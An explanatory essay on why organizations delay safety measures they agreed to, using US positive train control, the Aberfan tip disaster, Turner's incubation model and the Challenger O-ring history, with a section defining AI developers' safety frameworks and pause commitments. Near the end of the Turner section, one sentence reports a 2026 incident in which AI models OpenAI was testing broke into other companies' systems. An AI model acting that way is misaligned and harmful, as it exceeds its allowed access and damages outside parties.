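# Why organizations delay safety measures they have agreed are necessary, and whether AI developers do the same

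## What counts as delaying an agreed safety measure, and how to date it

Organizations that run dangerous technologies sometimes know about a hazard, accept that a particular precaution would reduce it, and still leave the precaution unfinished for years. NASA kept flying the space shuttle with a joint its engineers knew was faulty until Challenger broke apart in 1986. Sociologists, accident investigators and official inquiries have studied such cases for about 50 years. More recently, people have asked whether the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also delay agreed precautions. Those companies have made public promises about testing, reporting and protection, some with dates.

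A danger is an acknowledged hazard once the organization itself has recorded it as real. A precaution is an agreed measure once the organization has accepted or promised it, not when outsiders merely urge it. Critics tend to confuse acknowledged hazards with agreed measures. An organization accused of delay will often answer, sometimes correctly, that it never agreed to the measure.

One railroad accident involved three situations that look alike from outside. On February 16, 1996, a Maryland commuter train ran past a stop signal near Silver Spring and hit an Amtrak passenger train, killing three crew members and eight passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and can recommend remedies but not order them, reported its findings in *Safety Recommendation R-97-9 through -21* (1997).

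Before the accident, the freight railroad CSX, which owned the tracks the commuter train ran on, had rearranged the signals and removed the one between Kensington station and the junction where the trains collided. Engineers then passed their last warning signal before the station and had to remember it after the stop. Nobody had analyzed how much this relied on an engineer's memory, so nobody recognized the hazard, although the NTSB thought a specialist could have foreseen it. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, had considered requiring voice recorders in locomotive cabs but rejected the idea as unnecessary. When the Maryland transit authority applied for federal money for the new signals, it indicated that the project would later address advanced train control, equipment that intervenes when an engineer misses a signal. When investigators asked about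 this, transit officials had no current plans for it.

Only the transit authority's dropped plan for train control counts as delay. Its commitment was weak because it specified neither a system nor a date, but the authority had raised the measure itself and then let it lapse. The unexamined signal change was a failure of foresight. The FRA's refusal of voice recorders was a decision that, right or wrong, the people who made it can defend on its merits.

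### The four dates

An assessor needs four dates. The acknowledgment date is when the organization first recorded the hazard as real, and the agreement date is when it accepted or promised a specific measure. The due date is the deadline that the organization or a law set for having the measure in place. The completion date is when the measure works in practice everywhere it was meant to apply.

Between acknowledgment and agreement lies the decision lag, during which the organization may quite properly be weighing remedies. From agreement to the due date runs the allowed time, and from the due date to completion the overrun. The implementation lag is the whole stretch from agreement to completion:

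implementation lag = allowed time + overrun

Counting installed equipment can date completion too early, because the equipment may not work. *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, gives examples from abroad. In China, 40 passengers died in a 2011 train collision on a line whose control system had not been tested enough. In Spain, 79 people died in 2013 after operators had switched off the control system on a second set of locomotives because it was malfunctioning.

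It can also be hard to tell whether an organization has agreed to a measure, because organizations often reply "yes, but not yet," which can mean anything from a firm plan to a polite refusal. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents at chemical plants, accepts a reply to a recommendation only if it describes a planned action that would meet the recommendation's objective and includes a written timetable. It treats silence for 270 days as unacceptable. By that standard, an organization that supports a measure but gives no timetable has not agreed to it.

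### Positive train control in the United States

The history of positive train control is unusually well documented, so each lag can be measured. The United States Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2008) defines it as a system designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering track where crews are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. Radio and trackside equipment send the onboard computer both speed limits and permission to proceed. If the train exceeds either, the computer slows or stops it.

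The NTSB traces its campaign for positive train control to a head-on collision at Darien, Connecticut, in August 1969. In January 2021 it said that it had called for the technology for more than 50 years, and it counted 154 accidents that the technology would have prevented, the first at Darien and the last at Carey, Ohio, in 2019 (NTSB, 2021). If the delay is dated from the Darien collision, it lasted half a century.

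Schanoes, a retired manager from the New York commuter railroad Metro-North, had already disputed this way of dating the delay in 2019. His *PTC's 50th Anniversary?* went back to the wording of the 1970 recommendation. The NTSB had asked the FRA, if Congress gave it the necessary powers, to study the feasibility of requiring some form of automatic train control at places where passenger trains have to meet other trains. The FRA sponsored the research and replied that the cost and the amount of equipment made such a system infeasible for the time being. The NTSB then closed the file and marked the outcome "acceptable action." Schanoes is right that the NTSB requested a study in 1970 and got one.

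Later requests were more demanding. In 1971 the NTSB asked the FRA for a program that would require automatic speed control on all passenger trains, while conceding that the railroads could not then afford large investments in signals. In 1987, in *Safety Recommendation R-87-16*, the NTSB asked for federal standards requiring equipment on mainline track that would keep all trains apart, and complained of more than ten years of "unfulfilled expectations." This was recognizably a request for the safety measure itself. After Silver Spring the NTSB asked again, this time for every line with commuter or intercity passenger trains. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FRA answered in 1998 that signal technology was expensive and that heavily burdening passenger railroads might push travelers onto less safe forms of transport. In 2004 the FRA told Congress that the costs outweighed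 the direct safety benefits, though it expected the technology to become more affordable.

Then, on September 12, 2008, a commuter train and a freight train collided at Chatsworth, California, killing 25 people. Congress had already been working on a rail safety bill, and the president signed it on October 16. It required the main freight railroads and the passenger railroads to have positive train control on specified lines by December 31, 2015. In August 2015, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Status Report* (2015) warned that most railroads would miss that deadline. Congress moved it to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that had installed their hardware and acquired their radio spectrum by then. On December 29, 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 route miles where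 the law required it.

The table measures the time from each possible starting point to that announcement.

| Starting point | Date | Time to December 29, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB asks for a feasibility study | 1970 | about 50 years |
| NTSB asks for a program of automatic speed control on passenger trains | 1971 | about 49 years |
| NTSB asks for equipment to keep all mainline trains apart | 1987 | about 33 years |
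| NTSB asks for the system on all passenger lines | August 28, 1997 | 23 years 4 months |
| Congress makes the system compulsory | October 16, 2008 | 12 years 2 months |
| Original deadline | December 31, 2015 | 5 years, less two days |
| First extended deadline | December 31, 2018 | 2 years, less two days |
| Final deadline | December 31, 2020 | two days early |

Depending on how one measures it, the work was either delayed fifty years or finished with two days to spare. The FRA used the most flattering measure in its announcement, which described the work as complete "prior to the statutory deadline." One could also start the count earlier than the NTSB does, because federal regulators ordered an earlier generation of automatic train control onto about 5,000 miles of track in 1922.

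For the country as a whole, 2008 is the agreement date that best fits the definitions. Every earlier entry in the table is a request from an agency that could not compel action, addressed to a regulator that kept declining or postponing. The strongest case for an earlier date is 1993, when the NTSB asked for a firm timetable. The FRA responded by seeking a "final system definition, migration path, and timetable" by December 1994, and the NTSB rated this response acceptable, but the FRA had only planned to obtain a timetable and had not yet set one. For an individual railroad, the delay could instead be counted from April 2010, the end of the 18 months the law gave each company to submit its own plan. That would cut the implementation lag to 10 years and 8 months.

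With 2008 as the starting date, the allowed time was 7 years and 2 months and the overrun was almost 5 years. The overrun is the more reliable figure because it doesn't depend on the starting date. It does depend on the deadline, and should be measured from the original one, with each extension recorded beside it. Otherwise an organization could erase any overrun by moving its own deadline.

The FRA deserves some blame for the years before 2008. After Silver Spring it issued an emergency order in which it described certain practices on passenger railroads as an "imminent and unacceptable threat" and called a highly effective train control system the most effective way to prevent collisions. The decision lag between that acknowledgment and the law was about twelve years. In its favor, the FRA had weighed the costs against the benefits. In 2009 it put the capital cost at more than $10 billion,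 maintenance at $850 million a year, and safety benefits at $90 million a year, so maintenance alone would cost more than nine times what the system was expected to save. Of the 7,695 rail-related deaths in the ten years to February 2016, 95 percent involved trespassers or road crossings, which the system does not address. The FRA may have put too low a value on rare disasters, but it had considered the measure and decided against it, as it did with the voice recorders.

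The number of deaths attributable to delay, like the number of years, shrinks when the delay is dated from a later point. The NTSB statement that Schanoes quotes puts the toll at nearly 300 lives in the half century since Darien. In *The State of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, Sumwalt (2018), then NTSB chairman, testified that 22 preventable accidents had killed 29 people since the 2008 law. Eight of those 29 died in May 2015, more than seven months before the original deadline, when an Amtrak train entered a 50-mile-an-hour curve in Philadelphia at 106. The accidents that Sumwalt describes after that deadline killed five people: three near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017 and two at Cayce, South Carolina, in February 2018. A charge that railroads missed their deadline should start from those five deaths, which are a minimum because Sumwalt describes only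 some of the 22 accidents.

Even the word "preventable" is disputed. Schanoes objects that satellite positioning was not readily available to civilians until the 1990s, so a system that relies on it could not have stopped a crash in 1969. This is a fair objection to the full count of 154, but it proves less than he suggests, because simpler devices that stop a train automatically are much older. The NTSB noted in 1987 that busy lines had used systems for keeping trains apart in the 1930s, which many railroads later downgraded or dismantled to save money. The Congressional Research Service adds that neither the Chatsworth railroad nor Metro-North, which had a fatal derailment in the Bronx in 2013, had fully deployed long-standing signal technology that could have reduced the risk.

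Part of the time allowed in 2008 was justified, because installing a safety system on a working railroad creates some danger of its own. At Cayce, the railroad had switched off the signals for work that included preparation for positive train control. Someone left a switch in the wrong position, and the passenger train ran into a parked freight train. A collision at Granger, Wyoming, in 2016 happened in much the same way.

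### The forms delay takes

Delay is easiest to see when an organization delivers the whole measure after its due date. Partial delivery is harder to spot, particularly when the organization reports on inputs such as installed hardware. According to the Department of Transportation's *Background*, twelve railroads had installed all their hardware by late 2017, but only eight of the 37 railroads that had to equip their own tracks had even conditional certification. As of September 30, 2017, 21 months after the original deadline, the system was running on 45 percent of the required route miles owned by freight railroads and 24 percent of those owned by passenger railroads.

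An organization can also replace a measure with a weaker one. After Cayce, the NTSB urgently asked the FRA to order trains to slow down when approaching a recently moved switch in an area where the signals were off. The FRA instead published a draft advisory that would have recommended good practice without requiring it. Sumwalt told Congress that the NTSB had rated this an unacceptable response. The FRA had never agreed to issue an order, so this was not delay in the strict sense, but the substitution is typical in that advice replaces a rule and the subject still appears to have received attention.

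Redefinition keeps a measure's name but changes what it covers. The 2008 law at first applied to about 70,000 miles of track, including busy freight lines that carried cargo such as chlorine, which is poisonous to inhale. Railroads found they could avoid the requirement on some lines by sending such cargo by other routes. The FRA accepted this in a rule that took effect in July 2012, and the total fell to about 60,000 miles. A railroad could then complete the required work without equipping every line originally covered.

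Completion should be judged against the scope the organization agreed to, not the scope an observer would have liked. Sumwalt pointed out that only about 58,000 of the network's 134,000 route miles would ever have positive train control, and that Amtrak would keep running trains over 1,400 miles without it. Those gaps may be unwise, but nobody had promised to close them. A gap that came to light later is harder to classify. Trains' *NTSB report on NS rear-end collision urges FRA to finish research* (2025) covers a rear-end crash in March 2024 between trains moving under a rule that limits them to 20 miles an hour. The NTSB found that the lack of positive train control safeguards under that rule had contributed to the crash. The legal definition of the system includes preventing collisions between trains and makes no exception for slow ones. December 2020 is still the sensible completion date,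 because the FRA had certified that each system met its technical requirements, but someone reading the definition literally could call the work unfinished.

### Telling delay from honest revision

Organizations also drop or change measures for good reasons, and the NTSB has categories for these cases. Its *Status Explanation* lists "acceptable alternate action" for a recipient that has met the objective another way, "reconsidered" for one that rejects a recommendation with reasons the board accepts, and "no longer applicable" for recommendations that later events have made irrelevant. The board can rate a response unacceptable either because the recipient disagrees and fails to persuade the board, or because the recipient is not acting in good time.

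Most promises have no board to rule on them. An outsider can get some of the way with four questions:

1. Did the organization announce the change before the measure fell due?
2. Did it give new evidence for the change?
3. Did it reassess the hazard itself?
4. Did it put anything in the measure's place?

Announcing a change to a commitment after the due date suggests that the organization had already missed its target and was revising the commitment to fit. An earlier announcement proves much less, because it is easy to make. New evidence may concern the hazard, the measure or the practical difficulties. Evidence that a measure does not work is a reason to abandon it, whereas evidence that it is harder than expected is usually only a reason to take longer. Whether the organization has changed its view of the hazard matters most, because if it still calls the danger serious but withdraws the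 precaution without replacing it, it has changed its view only of its own obligations.

Judged by these questions, the 2012 cut in mileage was on balance a revision. The FRA made it more than three years before the deadline. The new fact was the rerouting of the poisonous cargo. The Congressional Research Service describes the rerouting as a way to avoid the requirement, so the motive was partly cost. But the rerouting also removed the hazard that had brought those lines under the law, because they would carry neither that cargo nor passengers.

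The 2015 extension, by contrast, was a delay, though an openly declared and partly excusable one. Congress passed it on October 29, two months before the deadline, but the trouble had been visible since at least February 2013, when an FRA official at an NTSB forum could name only four railroads that were perhaps on schedule. The railroads gave evidence of real obstacles, including testing many subsystems, a shortage of radio spectrum in cities, and software that had to work across companies. None of this evidence suggested that collisions had become less likely or less deadly. There was also no general substitute in the meantime, although after the Bronx derailment the FRA ordered Metro-North to add speed control to its signals and to station a second crew member on trains at certain places.

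### The terms AI developers use

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training, the automatic adjustment of its internal numbers using very large amounts of data, rather than from rules that programmers write. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. Training can produce abilities that nobody planned, so developers have to test what a new model can do and how it behaves. This testing is called evaluation.

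A safety framework is the document in which a developer publishes which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It centers on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it requires stronger protection. A threshold might be the point at which a model could give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The protections are called safeguards, and they include filters that block dangerous requests and security measures that keep thieves from copying the model. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has made these frameworks compulsory for large developers. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a framework must disclose how the company defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk.

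A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on a particular model's tests and risks. SB 53 requires a similar document, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, including its intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Sixteen companies made such a promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes their commitment to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds.

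Few of these measures have a set due date like the one Congress gave the railroads. A system card is due when the model comes out, and a stronger safeguard is due when an evaluation shows that a model has reached the threshold, or when the developer can no longer rule that out. A company that tests late or badly therefore also delays the point at which its safeguards can be called overdue. An assessor has to establish when the evaluation took place before calculating any of the lags.

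## The incubation period: how warnings build up without leading to action

The four dates show how long an organization took to act, but explaining the delay also requires looking at what people inside it noticed and how they understood it. Many accounts of organizational disasters build on the work of Barry Turner, a British sociologist who asked what stops people from using the warnings they already have.

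*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared the public inquiries into three disasters: the collapse of a heap of mine waste onto a school at Aberfan, Wales, in 1966; a collision between a train and a heavy road transporter at Hixon, England, in 1968; and a fire at the Summerland leisure center on the Isle of Man in 1973. Turner found that trouble had been building for years before each disaster, and he called this time the incubation period. His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) drew on British inquiries from an 11-year period.

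Turner thought that one person's mistake could rarely cause a disaster by itself in a place believed to be fairly safe. In a passage quoted in the retrospective article *Barry Turner*, he argued that the mistake also needs time and the resources of a large organization. Such an organization can carry out an error systematically. For example, a mining company that picks the wrong hillside for its waste will keep adding to the pile every working day.

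### The six stages

Turner defined disaster partly by what people had believed beforehand. The Portuguese teaching slides *A incubação dos desastres* summarize the definition in the book's 1997 edition, which Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death. A disaster threatens a society, or a fairly self-sufficient part of one, because precautions that people had accepted as adequate collapse. Turner divided its development into six stages:

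1. At the starting point, people share beliefs about the hazards around them, and their laws, codes and customs match those beliefs.
2. During the incubation period, events that contradict the beliefs accumulate, but people don't notice them or misunderstand them.
3. A precipitating event, such as an explosion or a slide, forces people to see the situation differently. It connects with many of the earlier events and exposes a gap in defenses that had seemed secure.
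4. At the onset, the immediate harm follows, quickly or slowly, over a small area or a large one.
5. During rescue and salvage, people improvise and make their first hurried changes to what they believe.
6. In full cultural readjustment, an inquiry investigates, and people revise their beliefs and precautions.

Turner observed that before a disaster people face an "ill-structured" problem, with scattered facts and no agreed question, and that the inquiry turns it into a well-structured one. Anyone who learns about the problem from the inquiry report therefore sees it more clearly defined than it was for the people who had to deal with it.

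### Why people miss the warnings

Turner explained the incubation period by several recurring features. People fit new events into rigid beliefs about what is dangerous. A real but lesser problem, which he called a decoy, draws attention away from a larger one. Insiders dismiss complaints from outsiders because they assume outsiders know less. Information is scattered among people who each have too little of it to see the danger. "Strangers," such as visitors and trespassers, behave on a dangerous site in ways its managers never planned for. Rules fall out of date, and people break them without anyone noticing or caring. When people do notice signs of danger, they play them down because they are reluctant to fear the worst.

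In *Disaster Incubation*, Chris Ansell relays the sociologist Hopkins's list of forms the information problem can take: the information may be completely unknown, somebody may note it without appreciating its significance, nobody may put the pieces together, staff may keep bad news from senior managers, or the organization may have no category for it. In all but the first case, somebody has at least part of the information.

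### Aberfan, 1939 to 1966

Mining companies in South Wales piled their waste on hillsides, often above villages, in heaps called tips. On December 5, 1939, a tip belonging to the Powell Duffryn company slid at Cilfynydd, five miles from Aberfan. About 180,000 tons of waste crossed a main road and blocked a river, but killed nobody. According to *Aberfan* (Petley, 2016), a landslide specialist's account that quotes the official Tribunal's report at length, a company engineer wrote a memorandum on sliding tips that same month. The Tribunal thought that heeding it would probably have prevented the Aberfan disaster. The area's chief engineer gave a copy to his son, who later became a divisional engineer at the National Coal Board, the public body that took over Britain's mines in 1947, but the memorandum stayed in a drawer until 1965.

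Its advice included a 20-foot limit on tips built on slopes like Aberfan's, according to a passage of the Tribunal's report that an MP read out in the House of Commons. Hansard (1967), the official record of parliamentary debates, contains that debate and much of the history of the complaints.

Part of Tip 4 at Aberfan slid about 500 meters down the mountain in 1944, and Tip 5 slipped sometime between 1947 and 1951. In 1958 the Coal Board started Tip 7 on the same mountainside, partly over springs. The second part of Petley's *Aberfan* reproduces the Tribunal's finding that available maps marked the water and that the site needed a survey but was never surveyed. Water collected inside the tip. When water fills the gaps in loose waste, a small slip can shift the weight of the heap from the solid grains onto the water. The heap then loses almost all its strength and flows.

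Merthyr Tydfil's borough council began complaining to the Coal Board in July 1959. In 1963 the borough engineer wrote of fears that slurry, a mixture of water and fine waste, would endanger people and property near the tips. His deputy headed a series of letters "Danger from coal slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools." In 1964 the *Merthyr Express* reported that Councillor Gwyneth Williams had warned the planning committee that the tip could threaten the whole school if it moved.

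The Coal Board told the borough engineer in 1950 that it was constantly checking all the tips, and it answered later complaints by saying experts were dealing with them. Alderman Tudor, who raised the matter in a consultative committee, told the Tribunal that as a layman he could not argue with an official who knew far more about mines. Councillors deferred to the Board's expertise, although nobody had applied it to the tips.

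Late in 1963, Tip 7 slid. A miners' union official saw a hole in it 80 to 90 yards wide. The Coal Board called the movement a "tailings run," meaning that fine wet waste had washed off the surface and left the tip stable. It stopped adding fine wet waste but kept adding ordinary waste. At the Tribunal, the Board's own expert witness agreed that an aerial photograph showed the tip itself had slipped, and that anyone who investigated properly would have seen the effects.

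At meetings in early 1965, the Coal Board agreed to deal with clogged pipes and ditches that were causing floods around the school, but by October 1966 it had done nothing about them. The work was meant to prevent floods, and it would not obviously have kept Tip 7 standing, since the tip lay on top of springs. EBSCO's *Mining Debris Buries Welsh Village* says that residents, too, worried more about floods than about a collapse, which makes the flooding a good example of Turner's decoy.

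The foot of Tip 7 crept 20 to 30 feet downhill in the six months before the collapse. On the morning of October 21, 1966, workers found that the top had sunk nine or ten feet. They stopped tipping for the day and planned to choose a new position the following week. At 9:15 the tip gave way and buried the junior school and nearby houses, killing 116 children and 28 adults.

The Tribunal blamed the Coal Board, citing poor internal communication and the lack of any policy on tips. Mining law did not cover tip safety either. James Griffiths, an MP from the Welsh coalfield, told the Commons that neither the major reports on the industry in 1938 and 1944 nor the instructions for mine inspectors mentioned tips. He admitted that people who had grown up beneath the tips seldom thought of them as dangerous. According to Glamorgan Archives' *The Aberfan Tribunal*, the Coal Board did not have comprehensive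 information about its own tips until after the Tribunal.

There was little other land for tipping, and David Gibson-Watt, an opposition MP, raised the less innocent possibility that officials feared giving up Tip 7 would put the mine at risk of closure. The Tribunal investigated this but did not find enough evidence to support it.

Nearly all of Turner's features appear in this history, but Aberfan was one of the three cases he derived them from, so it illustrates his model rather than testing it.

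### When the organization already knows

Turner's model does not transfer directly to delayed safety measures, because he confined incubation to events that people failed to perceive or misperceived. He thought an incident caused only by a poor response to a recognized warning was more likely to be an ordinary accident. *A incubação dos desastres* lists four ways of failing to heed a warning: not perceiving it, not recognizing it as a sign of danger, misjudging the risk, or getting all of that right and still not responding effectively. Turner and Pidgeon excluded the fourth from incubation, so on a strict reading their model cannot explain why a company that understands a hazard and has promised a remedy fails to carry it out.

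The distinction is harder to make in practice. When people say that an organization knows something, they usually mean that somebody in it does. One Coal Board engineer had a memorandum about sliding tips, while the managers who sited Tip 7 overlooked springs that were on the map. An organization can also recognize a hazard in general but misread a particular event. After the 1963 slide, the Coal Board changed what went onto Tip 7 but mistook the slide for surface runoff.

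People can also misjudge how close a remedy is to working. The hazard that positive train control was meant to address was obvious, but counts of installed hardware could make the system seem closer to working than it was.

Rigid beliefs about whether a danger exists therefore explain less once the danger is on record, although people may be just as rigid about how much time they have. Decoys, dismissed complaints, scattered information and a reluctance to fear the worst can still slow a measure down. Outdated rules probably matter more, because until an agreed measure becomes a rule, people can neglect it while obeying every rule in force. Ansell reads incubation broadly enough to cover these cases, writing that the factors behind a disaster need not be hidden or completely unacknowledged and can develop amid neglect or fatalism. This reading makes the model more useful for studying delay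 but gives up the boundary that Turner drew. Diane Vaughan's normalization of deviance deals more directly with people who know about a fault and come to accept it.

The list of features also leaves out who gains from waiting and who has the power to wait. Turner's 1978 book does observe, however, that powerful organizations can choose which hazards they recognize and take the precautions they think necessary. At Aberfan, the council could write letters, but the Coal Board controlled the tip and employed the experts.

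Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, gave more weight to politics, identifying two common barriers to learning from disasters: difficulties with information, and blame and organizational politics. Better reporting may help with the information, but it can make the politics worse. A manager who records that a measure is overdue creates evidence against whoever was responsible for it, possibly including the manager. Some people in that position would probably write vaguer reports as the delay grows.

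The Coal Board resisted blame after the disaster. *The Aberfan tragedy* (Petley, 2016) recounts that the Board's chairman, Lord Robens, told a television reporter within two days that it had been "impossible to know" about the spring inside the tip. The Board contested its responsibility through most of the hearings. Robens eventually testified that the Board had realized before the hearings began that the tip's instability was reasonably detectable. This shows that fear of blame can delay an admission, but it is much weaker evidence that the same fear had stopped anyone from acting before 1966.

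### Hindsight, missing comparisons and a model that may fit anything

Turner cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight, and at Aberfan the caution is partly justified. According to EBSCO, engineers at the time did not expect mine waste that coarse to flow. The vast majority of the Tribunal's witnesses also denied having realized that a slide could reach the village. But maps showed the springs, the tip at Cilfynydd had flowed across a road, and Williams had pointed out the danger to the school two years before the disaster. One of the Coal Board's witnesses conceded that people could have appreciated all the geological features beforehand. The Coal Board had ample reason to investigate the tip properly and failed to do so, although it would be unfair to say that every competent engineer should have foreseen deaths in the school.

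Hindsight also makes the start of an incubation period somewhat arbitrary, because a historian can always find an earlier cause. At Aberfan, one could count almost 27 years from the memorandum, eight from the start of Tip 7, seven from the council's first complaint, or less than two from the agreement about drains. The acknowledgment date is a safer starting point for judging a delay because it depends on what the organization recorded at the time.

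A more damaging objection comes from Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied accidents in complex technologies. In a passage that *Barry Turner* reproduces, he complained that accident investigations examine systems that failed and ignore similar ones that did not. The complaint also applies to Turner, who worked from inquiry reports. South Wales had thousands of tips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 tips had a history of ignored complaints and missing surveys, and that the only tip to collapse was one of those 900. Learning that a tip had this history would raise its estimated chance of collapse only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 900. Inspections after Aberfan found potential instability in several other tips, which suggests that the conditions for a disaster were more common than disasters.

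The remedy is to compare cases where people acted with cases where they did not. Colonel Lancaster, an MP who knew the East Midlands coal industry, offered one such comparison in the Commons. He recalled that before 1947 a foreman on each tip there had to report unusual movement or any water at its base, and the colliery manager inspected the tip every three or four weeks. No regulation required this, but the mines did it because they had to compensate farmers when a tip spread. This is only one man's recollection, but it suggests that managers could control tips with ordinary methods when neglect cost them money.

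Turner hoped that his model would help people discuss less tragic failures of foresight, and *A incubação dos desastres* suggests applying the model's six stages to near misses. Researchers studying delay can go further and compare organizations that finished an agreed measure on time with others that did not, whether or not anything went wrong afterward.

Critics can also say that the model fits any history. Every large organization has unanswered complaints, old rules and people who don't talk to each other, so an investigator will always find some of these after a disaster. Perrow made a similar criticism of a later book that drew heavily on Turner. He wrote that everything in its general diagram for learning from accidents was equally important and connected. The safety writer Sidney Dekker makes nearly the opposite complaint. According to Ansell's summary, Dekker finds Turner's account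 too mechanical and says it directs attention to a broken component when the whole organization has drifted.

If the people in charge understood a warning correctly and decided to carry on, Turner's explanation is wrong for that case. The Federal Railroad Administration, for example, considered cab voice recorders and rejected them, so its refusal does not count as incubation. Excluding such cases causes a lot of trouble for the study of delay, but it is also the best defense against the charge that the model fits everything. An investigator who uses the model has to show that people missed or misread something, and documents from the time can prove the investigator wrong.

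In a book for executives on Turner's theory, Mike Lauder's main problem is hindsight, and he asks whether anyone could have identified the factors behind a failure without knowing that it would happen. He responds by adapting the theory, which explains past disasters, into frameworks that managers can use to foresee new ones. This is a sensible way to use Turner, but Lauder's fully worked example relies on an earlier application of the theory to a past case, so it cannot show that the frameworks work in advance. To show that, people would have to record their judgments about many organizations before knowing the outcomes, and include the organizations where nothing happened.

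### Signs to look for before a disaster

Until somebody runs that test, the features are better used to decide where to investigate than to predict disasters. An assessor can look for these signs while the outcome is still unknown:

- The organization answers repeated complaints by citing its expertise and cannot produce a recent inspection, with a date and the name of the person who did it.
- It gives an awkward event a milder name, as the Coal Board did with the "tailings run," without collecting evidence that would tell the two explanations apart.
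- Its visible work deals with a neighboring problem. The assessor should ask whether finishing that work would reduce the acknowledged hazard at all.
- A written warning exists, but the people who could act on it have never received it, or nobody has the job of replying.
- The agreed measure has no owner or date, and no rule or inspection regime covers it.
- The hazardous activity continues or grows while the measure is unfinished, and nobody has reassessed the risk for the meantime.
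- Progress reports become less specific over time, particularly when the people writing them would take the blame for lateness.

A single sign is weak evidence, because well-run organizations show some of them too. The signs are stronger evidence when a comparable organization facing the same hazard has finished the measure, as with the East Midlands tips. The assessor should also record what each person knew on each date before deciding that a warning was obvious. The same applies to the 2026 incident in which AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into other companies' systems. If the records show that the people in charge read the warnings correctly and still did not carry out the measure, the explanation is their incentives, workload or tolerance of the risk, and collecting more warnings is unlikely to change what they do.

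## Normalization of deviance: how a known fault becomes an accepted one

Turner's incubation period depends on people missing a danger or misreading it. The engineers responsible for the space shuttle's booster rockets found a fault in 1977, later measured the damage to the thousandth of an inch, and kept clearing the shuttle to fly until Challenger broke apart in January 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed their decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process the normalization of deviance. "Deviance" here means a departure from the organization's own standard for how its equipment should behave. People who accept the departure don't usually think they are breaking a rule, because they have reviewed the evidence, signed the forms and concluded that the equipment is safe.

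### Five steps, many times over

Vaughan found that decisions about the boosters kept passing through the same five steps:

1. A signal of danger appears, such as damage that the design does not allow for.
2. Officials acknowledge on the record that the risk is higher than they had thought.
3. Engineers review the evidence, looking for the cause and estimating how much damage the part can stand.
4. Officials formally accept the risk and give their reasons.
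5. The shuttle launches.

If the launch succeeds, it becomes evidence in the next review. At the first review, the reviewers have only the design standard to compare the damage with. By the second, they also have a signed decision that a certain amount of damage is safe, and a flight that returned with that damage. Anyone who wants to fly again only has to show that the new damage is no worse, while anyone who wants to stop has to argue that the earlier decision was wrong, often to the people who made it. Over several reviews, small departures from the standard can add up to a large one.

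People also tend to stop reporting damage once they have accepted it. Lawrence Mulloy managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center from late 1982. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of Marshall, quotes his later admission that after accepting the damage and coming to expect it, NASA no longer considered it an anomaly to resolve before the next flight.

Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the signals were confusing. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Others seemed too unusual to happen again. Eventually the damage became so frequent that it looked like normal operation.

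### The O-rings, 1977 to 1985

Each booster came in steel segments that workers stacked at the launch site. A pair of rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap where two segments met, which engineers called a field joint. Putty was supposed to keep the burning gas away from the rings. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) says that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, so any contact was a departure from the original standard.

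In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch, although Thiokol had predicted it would close. The pressure made the case walls bulge, which bent the two halves of the joint apart and could lift the second ring off the metal it was meant to seal against, an effect engineers called joint rotation. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and that the best long-term fix was to redesign part of the joint. He also wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to his superiors in 1978 and 1979. The commission found no reply to either. Thiokol blamed the leak on the test, which had pressurized the same hardware 20 times. When full-scale motors then fired without leaking, Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol.

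The shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, produced the first erosion, 0.053 inch deep. NASA did not discuss it at the top-level review before the third flight. The acknowledgment date is December 17, 1982, when Marshall accepted, after more tests, that the second ring might not work once the joint had rotated. It moved the joint from "Criticality 1R," for parts with a backup, to "Criticality 1," for parts without one, and recorded that a leak could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Since NASA's rules required a backup, the joint now needed a waiver, which a headquarters official signed on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch.

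The later rounds show the standard moving. Some of the damage was in another joint, where the nozzle met the rest of the motor.

| Flight | What engineers found | Reason for flying again |
|---|---|---|
| February 1984 | Erosion of about 0.05 inch in a field joint, and damage in a nozzle joint | Erosion could not exceed 0.090 inch, and a ring with 0.095 inch cut away had still sealed in a laboratory |
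| January 1985 | Hot gas past the first ring in two field joints, and heat damage to a second ring | Exposure was brief and there was a backup |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, a first ring that never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch, and a second ring that had lost 0.032 inch | A stronger leak test would catch such a ring before launch |
| October 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint and hot gas past the first ring in two field joints | The damage was within previously accepted experience |

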